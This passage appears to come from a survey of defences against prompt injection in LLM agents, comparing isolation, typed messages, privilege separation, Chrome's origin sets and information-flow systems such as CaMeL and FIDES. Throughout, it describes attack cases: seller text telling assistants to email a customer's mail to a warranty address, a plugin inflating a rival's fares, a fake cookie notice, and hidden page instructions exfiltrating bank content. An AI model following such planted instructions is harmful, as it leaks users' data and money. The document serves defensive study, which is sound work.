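Suppose the user asks the agent to email Alice the receipt for the mouse. With the shopping and email plugins from the earlier example, IsolateGPT would work like this:

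1. The hub's planner picks the email plugin for the job and notes that the shopping plugin may have to help.
2. With the user's permission, the hub starts the email spoke and gives it the request and Alice's address.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs an order lookup. Its operator asks the hub for that function, and the user approves.
4. The hub sends back the formats for the request and the reply. It uses a temporary identifier for the shopping plugin, so the email spoke doesn't learn the plugin's name.
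5. The email spoke fills in the request, and the hub passes it to the shopping spoke once the user agrees.
6. The shopping spoke finds the order and returns the receipt. The user approves this transfer too.
7. The email spoke writes the message, and the user approves it before it goes out.

That makes five approvals for one receipt. Users can save a permission for the session or permanently, except for actions they can't undo, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

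### The same request with hostile text

Suppose the shop's order record contains a paragraph in which the seller tells AI assistants to send the customer's recent emails to a warranty address. The shopping spoke's model reads it but has no email tool, so if it follows the instruction, it has to send the hub a request for help with email. The hub's plan has the email plugin calling the shopping plugin, not the reverse, so the user should see a warning that the request is unexpected and can stop the attack by refusing.

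The paragraph could also be sent inside the receipt. If the reply format has a text field, the shopping spoke can copy the paragraph into it, and the message will pass the format check. Because this transfer is expected, it doesn't trigger a warning from the hub. The email spoke's model, which has access to the user's mailbox, then reads the paragraph, and the approval in step 7 is the only remaining safeguard against the attacker getting to the mail.

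Wu and colleagues know about this weakness. They see no foolproof way to detect hostile instructions automatically, so when plugins exchange free text they rely on the user to read it. They also don't try to stop attacks that stay within a single plugin.

### What the tests of IsolateGPT found

The researchers compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a similar system in which all plugins share one context. They ran 1,598 attacks, made up of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases and 544 new ones aimed at data in the system's own memory. Both systems used a long-outdated 2023 version of GPT-4.

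Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. Across all the tests, 22.9% of the attacks compromised the first plugin they targeted. To steal data from one plugin through another, an attack also had to compromise a second plugin, and 81.3% of the attacks that compromised the first did so.

With isolation, 7.6% of the attacks reached a permission dialog, and every dialog showed a warning. The success of these attacks would depend on the user's response. The instructions for reproducing the results assume that users refuse whenever they see a warning, but the researchers didn't test this with real users.

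If IsolateGPT's users refused only 13.6% of permission prompts, as testers did in Anthropic's study, about 6.6% of the attacks would succeed, roughly a third of the rate without isolation. A clear warning would probably raise the refusal rate. But all 1,598 cases were attacks, so they don't show how often legitimate requests would trigger the same warning, and people tend to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

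IsolateGPT was about as accurate as VanillaGPT on ordinary tasks, and for 75.73% of the 103 test queries it took less than 30% longer. That figure makes the system look faster than it is with plugins, because 42 of the queries used none. For the 21 queries in which plugins had to work together, the average time rose from 24.7 seconds with VanillaGPT to 49.3 with IsolateGPT. The test granted permissions automatically, so these times exclude the time users would spend reading permission dialogs. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of the queries.

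Isolation also helped when there was no attacker. In one demonstration, the user gave a medical plugin details of recent heart surgery to book an appointment, then asked for a flight to Paris. The travel plugin's description vaguely requested "personal user information", and VanillaGPT gave the plugin the surgery details as well. IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing anything, but a user who refused had to enter the booking details by hand.

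### When the hub reads everything

Wu and colleagues also demonstrated an attack with two taxi plugins, one of which was designed to add $10 to the other's fares. The attack worked on VanillaGPT and failed on IsolateGPT. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) later got a similar attack to work on IsolateGPT by having the hostile plugin return instructions along with its fare. A model in the hub read the plugin's output while deciding what to do next and reported an inflated fare for the other plugin.

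The spokes were still separate, but the hub's model read text from all of them, which recreated the shared context in the hub. The researchers also used a hostile plugin's description to make the hub's planner leave out the rival.

Their own system, ACE, avoids this by planning before it looks at any plugin. The plan is a short program with placeholder tools, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises it. ACE then matches the placeholders to installed plugins and runs each plugin in its own container. It treats the plugins' outputs as data of a declared type, such as a number or a string, and doesn't put them in a model's context.

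None of InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks led ACE to call an attacker's tool. This follows from the design, since the models that choose tools never read the hostile text. But ACE handled only 75.2% of the benchmark's user requests correctly with its best pair of models, and between 47.2% and 67.8% when a single model did all the planning. Most failures came from picking the wrong plugin or none.

ACE could probably send Alice her receipt, because the steps are clear from the request. It would struggle if the user asked it to deal with the morning's mail, because the right steps depend on what is in the mail. ACE also handles only one request at a time, without follow-up questions.

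Fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the content of a message either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can change the email's content even though it can't change the plan. Similarly, the seller's text could reach Alice in the receipt.

### Why some information has to cross

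*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, says context isolation is effective but makes it harder for agents to combine information from different sources. Complete isolation can make an agent safe but useless. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested a bug-fixing agent based on GPT-5.2 with attacks hidden in the bug reports. Without protection, the agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed 97.0% of the attacks. When one model read the reports and another tried to fix the code without receiving any messages from the first, both figures fell to zero.

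Some data must therefore cross the boundary between contexts, but too little to carry an attack. Two groups that share several members have tried limiting this data, one by type and the other by length.

### Messages that can't hold a sentence

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model reads untrusted text and another acts. The reading model can send the acting model only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. No single value can hold an instruction from an attacker, but a long enough list of numbers could encode one, so the researchers also limit how many values a message can contain.

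They built three agents this way and compared each with an unprotected version.

| Agent | What the acting model receives | Attack success, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Meeting scheduling (GPT-4o) | Suggested times from a fixed list of slots | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
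| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | File numbers, line numbers and categories | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The method did not reduce performance on tasks where a few values captured what mattered, such as a meeting time taken from an email. Reducing a bug report to a list of suspicious lines loses much more information, and the bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer bugs. Working out what its messages should contain also took considerable testing.

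The shopping agent would not have stopped the lamp attack, because its reading model handles only customer reviews and its acting model still reads the rest of the product page, including the seller's description. A developer could reduce the description to fields such as price, brightness and delivery date, but would have to decide in advance which facts a shopper might need. Those fields would be little help to a user who asked for a lamp that "looks good next to an oak desk".

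Typed messages can also carry false information. A hostile review can cause the model that reads it to give a good product a score of zero. The shopping agent takes the median score, so one such review makes little difference, but a seller who can post dozens of them could still change which product it chooses. Jacob and colleagues reasonably treat this as deception rather than prompt injection, although the user may still end up with the wrong product.

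Some text still has to pass from one context to another. In the scheduling agent, the meeting description goes into the calendar without the acting model reading it. This protects the scheduling agent, but any hostile text in the description would still reach the next agent that reads the user's calendar.

### Short hints instead of fixed types

In Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent, an exploring agent reads the untrusted text and sends the acting agent hints in ordinary language, each limited to 100 or 200 characters depending on the test. The exploring agent can see what the acting agent has done so far, so a hint needs to contain only what is missing for the next step. A detector also checks each hint for signs of prompt injection.

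This design restored all the usefulness lost under complete separation. The bug-fixing agent solved 62.5% of its bugs, slightly more than the unprotected version, and none of the standard attacks worked. The researchers then wrote attacks for this design. They took over the exploring agent every time and made it pass on hostile hints, and in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%) the acting agent eventually did what the attacker wanted. When they reran those 11 cases five times each, the attack never worked again, so the original successes were partly luck.

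Longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack. With hints of 50 or 100 characters, the agent cost about twice as much to run as the unprotected one. In separate tests with several kinds of tools, overall performance held up, but the share of tasks completed in the Slack workspace fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

The design assumes that strong models resist short attacks, which Hu and colleagues support with experiments but can't guarantee. That assumption may be safer for fixing bugs than for email. Deleting a file is unusual for a bug-fixing agent, and the acting agent can check a hint against the code. A wrong email address for Alice fits easily within 100 characters and looks ordinary, and the acting agent may have nothing to check it against.

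### Separate agents for reading and sending

A simpler approach is to give the tools for reading outside text to one agent and the dangerous tools to another. Cheng and Tsao tried this in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026). OpenClaw lets users run several agents with different tools. Their reader agent summarised incoming emails but couldn't send any, while their actor agent could send email but saw only the summaries.

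Of 22,899 attacks from a public Microsoft challenge, 649 worked against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. Only two of those 649 worked against the pair of agents. When a single agent had to convert each email into labelled fields, 92 still worked. Combining the pair of agents with labelled fields stopped all 649.

These results probably overstate the benefit a little. Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks because they had worked once against a single agent, and some would have failed on a second try even with no defence. The labelled fields also included free text, and some injected content survived in 63.7% of the summaries. It did no harm in this test, but unlike Hu and colleagues, who used hints, Cheng and Tsao didn't try attacks designed to survive summarising.

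Still, the reader agent could not send an email, no matter what it read, because OpenClaw gave it no tool for that. A subagent, a helper agent with its own context, provides this protection only if its tools are also limited. If it can use every plugin the main agent can, hostile text can still trick it into misusing them.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to credentials. Its untrusted agent starts with an empty context and gets an access token with few privileges, while the trusted agent keeps the user's full access. For the lamp request, the agent that reads listings could search for products but not open the order history.

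### What MCP leaves open

IsolateGPT's code is public, and the researchers worked with LlamaIndex to offer it as an add-on. But anyone who builds an agent on MCP has to provide the isolation themselves. *Breaking the Protocol*, a security analysis from January 2026, found that the MCP specification defined no isolation boundary between servers and gave users no way to set one.

The paper proposes an extension, AttestMCP, that prompts the user for authorisation before data moves between servers. With these prompts, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time and the agent completed 87.4% of its tasks. Blocking all data movement between servers cut attack success to 8.7% and task completion to 61.8%. The strict setting would be sensible for an agent that rarely combines plugins, but it would rule out sending Alice her receipt.

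### Chrome's limits on which sites an agent may use

Google Chrome isolates websites by running them in separate processes, but an agent can still carry data between sites because it keeps a history of the pages it has seen, as *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) points out.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's approach, called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate gating function determines whether a new site is relevant to the task, and it receives no web content that could mislead it. An agent shopping for a lamp might be allowed to read a review site and use the shop's site, but not open the user's webmail.

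If the user also wants the receipt emailed, the webmail site becomes relevant and goes on the list. Chrome then relies on other checks, starting with a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal. The critic sees only a description of the action, not the page. Chrome also tries to get the user's permission before the agent sends a message or completes a purchase.

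Chrome launched with only part of the design. In December 2025, Parker wrote that the first version tracked the sites where the agent could act, but not the separate list of sites it could read. Google planned to adjust the limits after seeing how they affected people's tasks. Google Cloud later described the limits as something Google was still extending.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI agents. In their attack, a hostile page embeds a page from another site, such as a bank. When the user asks for a summary, hidden instructions get the agent to include the bank's content and type the summary into a form that goes to the attacker. The researchers stole data this way with ChatGPT Atlas. They didn't complete the attack on Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome or Perplexity Comet, but found that all three gave the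 agent the access it would need.

For Chrome, this fits Parker's description. Under the full design, the agent would not see embedded content from a site that wasn't on its reading list, but the first version had no such list. Google acknowledged the report. OpenAI declined it because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. The omission does limit the evidence, since the researchers mainly tested what an agent could do once it had accepted hostile instructions.

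Brave, Edge and Firefox did better on security because their agents could do less. The most restrictive browsers gave the model limited information about a page, in a fixed format. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised people to be cautious with all agentic browsers, especially Claude for Chrome, which, as a browser extension, could run its own code in the pages a user visits.

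## Can the system track where data came from and block harmful transfers?

A harness can let plugins exchange data while recording where each piece came from and who may see it, then check that record before every tool call. This approach is called information-flow control, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces it to Dorothy Denning's work in 1976. When IsolateGPT's plugins exchange free text, the user has to spot any hostile instruction. Information-flow control can instead block a transfer based on where the data came from, without anyone having to judge the wording.

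### Labels and how they combine

The harness labels each piece of data for trust and secrecy. Data counts as untrusted if an outsider could have written it. The secrecy label can be a list of the people allowed to read the data. For example, a product listing is untrusted but anyone may read it, while only the user may read their order history.

When a result draws on two sources, it gets the stricter value for each part:

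(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here t is the trust level and R is the set of permitted readers. When data from two sources is combined, the result is "untrusted" if either source is untrusted, and only people permitted to read both sources may read it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about adding labels to real agents, gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Only people allowed to read both emails may read a reply based on both. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking.

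A model's output usually gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output. Once the context contains one untrusted item, the harness treats the model's next tool call as untrusted.

### A rule for the shopping and email plugins

Two rules would cover the most dangerous calls in the shopping and email pair:

- The agent may send an email if the decision to send it and the recipient's address are both trusted, or if the recipient may already read everything in it. Otherwise the harness asks the user.
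- The agent may buy a product if the decision to buy is trusted and the price is within the user's limit. Otherwise the harness asks the user.

A decision is trusted if the model had read no untrusted data before making it. The email rule resembles a sample policy that Microsoft published for posting messages to a Teams channel.

Suppose the user types an accountant's address and asks the agent to send the lamp receipt to it. In a second case, the lamp seller includes a paragraph telling the agent to send the order history to a warranty address.

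| | Receipt to the accountant | Orders to the warranty address |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | Trusted, because the user asked for it | Untrusted, because the model had read the listing |
| Address | Trusted, because the user typed it | Untrusted, because it came from the listing |
| Permitted readers of the data | The user | The user |
| Result | The harness sends the email | The harness stops the email and asks the user |

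The accountant isn't on the receipt's list of readers, so the email passes only because the user decided to send it and supplied the address. The warranty email meets neither condition. The check is ordinary code that looks only at labels, so more persuasive wording wouldn't help the seller.

The rules still leave the seller some influence. Since anyone may read a product listing, the seller's text could get the agent to email Alice the listing with a harmful link in it. Requiring a trusted decision for every email would prevent that. The purchase rule can't require a trusted product, because the agent finds products by searching and all search results are untrusted. The seller might therefore still get the agent to choose a worse lamp.

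A bigger problem is that the harness would stop the accountant's email, even though the user wanted it sent. An ordinary agent would read the receipt before sending it, and the receipt includes a product name that the seller wrote, so the decision to send would count as untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. Adding label checks to an ordinary agent cut the share of Slack tasks it completed from 93.3% to 20.0%. Information-flow control is useful only if the model that makes the decisions avoids reading untrusted text.

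### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the calls and stores the results under names such as $VAR1. The privileged model sees these names but not the results.

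To send the accountant a summary of the receipt, the privileged model would have the controller store the receipt as $VAR1. It would then have the quarantined model summarize $VAR1, store the summary as $VAR2, and email $VAR2 without having read either text. The controller can pass an answer from the quarantined model back to the privileged model only if the answer can't carry an instruction, for example because it must be chosen from a fixed list of categories.

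Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would also defeat it.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker while following its plan exactly.

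### CaMeL

The DeepMind paper, "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), introduced a system called CaMeL that adds data tracking to the two models. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it was the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. It works like this:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before any tool has run.
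2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries those tags over to anything it computes from that value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. Each policy is a short Python function.

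For the lamp request, the program would search for lamps, have the quarantined model pick one, and show it to the user. No line of the program reads past orders or sends email, and the seller's paragraph can't add one. Bob's request does require sending an email, but the address carries a tag showing it came from the notes, so a policy can block the call or require the user's confirmation.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the main guarantee as control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one. The policies add protection for the data passed to each call. All this assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that someone has written suitable policies.

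Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used AgentDojo's banking tasks to find out how much a fixed plan and policies each contribute to the defence. In 97 of 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a call that the task's program would never contain, and a fixed plan is usually enough to stop those attacks. In the other 47, the program might already contain the calls the attacker needed, so the defence depended on the policies.

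With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the tests but completed only 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as with the policies off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the full AgentDojo benchmark but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw completed 59.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, has a planner that chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still read everything else, and can ask a quarantined model to process the hidden data.

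The planner may also open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label. To limit the damage, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format and record that format in the label. Jacob and colleagues restricted format in a similar way with their typed messages. If the user asks the agent to add any meeting requests in their email to the calendar, the planner needs only a yes or no to decide whether to continue. A policy can allow a yes or no derived from untrusted data while still blocking full sentences derived from it.

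Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

After the researchers removed results that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks and none succeeded against FIDES with checks. Against FIDES without checks, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding data was not enough to stop them all. FIDES completed eight percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks when using GPT-4o, and 16 points more when using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time.

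The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that secret data can't itself flow to a place where an outsider could read it, although the agent's choices may still reveal something about it. The proof assumes the model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, but real models often aren't.

Like CaMeL, FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Both can protect against the lamp seller, but their guarantees don't cover a malicious plugin maker who hides instructions in a description, as Invariant Labs did. Labelling descriptions as untrusted would be an awkward fix, because the planner reads them first and every later decision would then count as untrusted.

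### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Like ACE, CaMeL does poorly on requests where the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads, such as dealing with the morning's email. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks this way, including more than 40% of those in banking and Slack.

CaMeL can handle some tasks by writing branches for each possibility in advance. That gets difficult when the agent operates a computer through its screen, where almost anything might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to such tasks. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

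An attacker can also steer an agent into a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. Many of the plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice in an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The click was part of the plan, so control-flow integrity didn't prevent it.

A plan can even remove its own protection. One banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could call any tool specified in the file. With the policies off, two attacks succeeded this way.

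### Labels that spread

In a long task, strict labels tend to spread until they block much of what the agent needs to do, a problem researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They divided tasks of 20 tool calls among several agents and counted the calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had received some.

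Routing messages through a central agent made the problem worse, because the central agent picked up every label. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents helped in every arrangement, which supports using a dedicated banking agent. But even an ideal arrangement didn't stop labels from spreading. The simulation couldn't relax labels, so it shows the worst case.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent open a temporary branch of the conversation to read untrusted data. The branch returns only fields in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the harness then discards the branch. The main conversation keeps its label if the deployment's rules accept those fields as trusted. In a benchmark of office tasks, removing these branches cut one model's completion rate from 88% to 56.5%. APPA also suggests ways to proceed after a block, such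 as getting a missing approval, and removing those suggestions cut the rate to 35%. None of the 1,320 attack runs against APPA succeeded, but the team has ties to the software vendor Archestra and ran the tests itself.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the dual-LLM pattern in another way. A helper agent that has read untrusted text can still use tools, but only those its new label allows. With the shopping and email pair, the helper could read a listing and run another product search, but not send an email.

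Sometimes the only solution is to make an exception to the rules on data transfers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds of exception. Declassification releases particular secret data, such as the accountant's receipt, and endorsement lets particular untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill described in a file needs to endorse the payment details.

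### False data that breaks no rule

Endorsement also lets some attacks succeed. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose label checks are always on and that can endorse data. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. Both replaced the bill with a false one, which the agent paid because the user had asked it to pay whatever bill the file contained. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent also couldn't complete the legitimate request.

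CaMeL's original evaluation also counted this attack as a success, and its developers treated it as something the system isn't meant to prevent. A label shows who could have written a bill, but not whether the user owes the money. A quarantined model can also give false answers, such as the product scores in Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent.

Labels can still make a payment approval prompt more useful by showing that the account number came from a file an outsider could have changed.

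### What the agent's actions reveal

Suppose a user asks the agent to book a hotel only if their bank balance is above £1,000. The booking doesn't contain the balance, but a hotel that knew about the condition would learn that the user has more than £1,000. FIDES doesn't try to prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would require blocking almost every visible action after the agent reads something secret.

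CaMeL tracks secrets through conditions, but Garby and colleagues found that if a secret causes the program to skip a line, CaMeL doesn't update the label of the variable that the line would have changed. That variable can then reveal the secret while still labeled public. They also found that whether a policy blocks a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and CaMeL's retry mechanism could let a program repeat this until it has revealed the whole secret.

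The lamp seller would probably struggle to use either leak, because they don't write CaMeL's program. The leaks are more worrying if the privileged model is compromised. Garby and colleagues' system closes the gap involving skipped lines, and they used proof-checking software to verify its guarantee. The guarantee still allows information to leak through whether a program finishes.

### Passing work to another agent

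Tracking can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies switched on. The user asked for job applicants to be summarized and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent then put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

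The fix was to send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output, and keeps the labels on data passed to the next agent. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the fix. This matters for plugins because a plugin may have its own agent. If that agent runs on the plugin maker's servers, the user's harness can't make it keep the labels.

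### Who writes the labels and rules

Willison's main worry about CaMeL is that people have to write and maintain its policies. He finds security policies hard to think through despite two decades in the field. Even the two seemingly simple rules for the shopping and email pair involve difficult choices about links sent to friends and products found in search results.

A company can do this for its users, but it takes a lot of work. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway, a developer has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. PromptArmor's count of connector changes suggests that someone would also have to revisit this work often.

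Missing labels are riskier than strict ones. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that its version of FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If nobody had labelled the shopping plugin, the seller's paragraph would count as trusted, and so would the decision to email the orders. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until someone labelled every tool.

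*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's whole program for rule violations before any tool runs. One rule, for example, forbids money transfers from taking their recipient or amount from untrusted data. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can try to write a better plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it has to allow for every way a loop could run.

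### Current costs

The drop in task completion caused by tracking data is shrinking as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Their fix for passing work between agents lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point.

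Policies can reduce task completion by much more than that. Garby and colleagues cite CaMeL's results in banking and tests of TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and eight with them. *Language-Based Agent Control*, the paper that presents TypeGuard, concludes that many of the benchmark's tasks require transfers that no secure policy would allow, so better models can't recover all of the loss.

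CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. A cheaper model can do the quarantined reading, which would offset part of the cost.

Asking the user when a call breaks a rule can save some tasks, but it adds prompts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) introduces Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planner tries to avoid calls that would need approval. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the whole set of tasks and completed 73.2% of them, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. The reduction in prompts seems worth the lower completion rate, because people rarely refuse a dangerous request after seeing many prompts.

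AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to be a good test of the security of an agent with a current model. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of the benchmark without CaMeL, although stronger attacks might have succeeded. The case for information-flow control now rests more on what it guarantees when a model is deceived than on its scores against these attacks.

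### Use in products

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental label checks in Copilot CLI, a coding agent. These checks don't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or any other company's MCP servers. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results if a developer turns the feature on.

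These labels would stop the attack in which a public issue led Claude to publish a user's salary. Once the agent has read the untrusted issue and the salary from a private repository, posting publicly would complete the lethal trifecta, so the policy blocks it. Unlike GitHub's secret scanner, the policy doesn't depend on detecting that a salary is sensitive.

However, the server labels everything in a private repository as trusted. This is convenient for developers, but private projects can contain text from strangers, as Jira projects did when companies turned support emails into tickets. Hostile text copied into a private repository would get the trusted label too.

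MCP has no standard format for labels, so Microsoft puts them in a general-purpose field that other software can ignore. Microsoft plans to propose a standard with the MCP community. Until plugins from different makers use a standard format, a harness that combines them will have to supply many of the labels itself.
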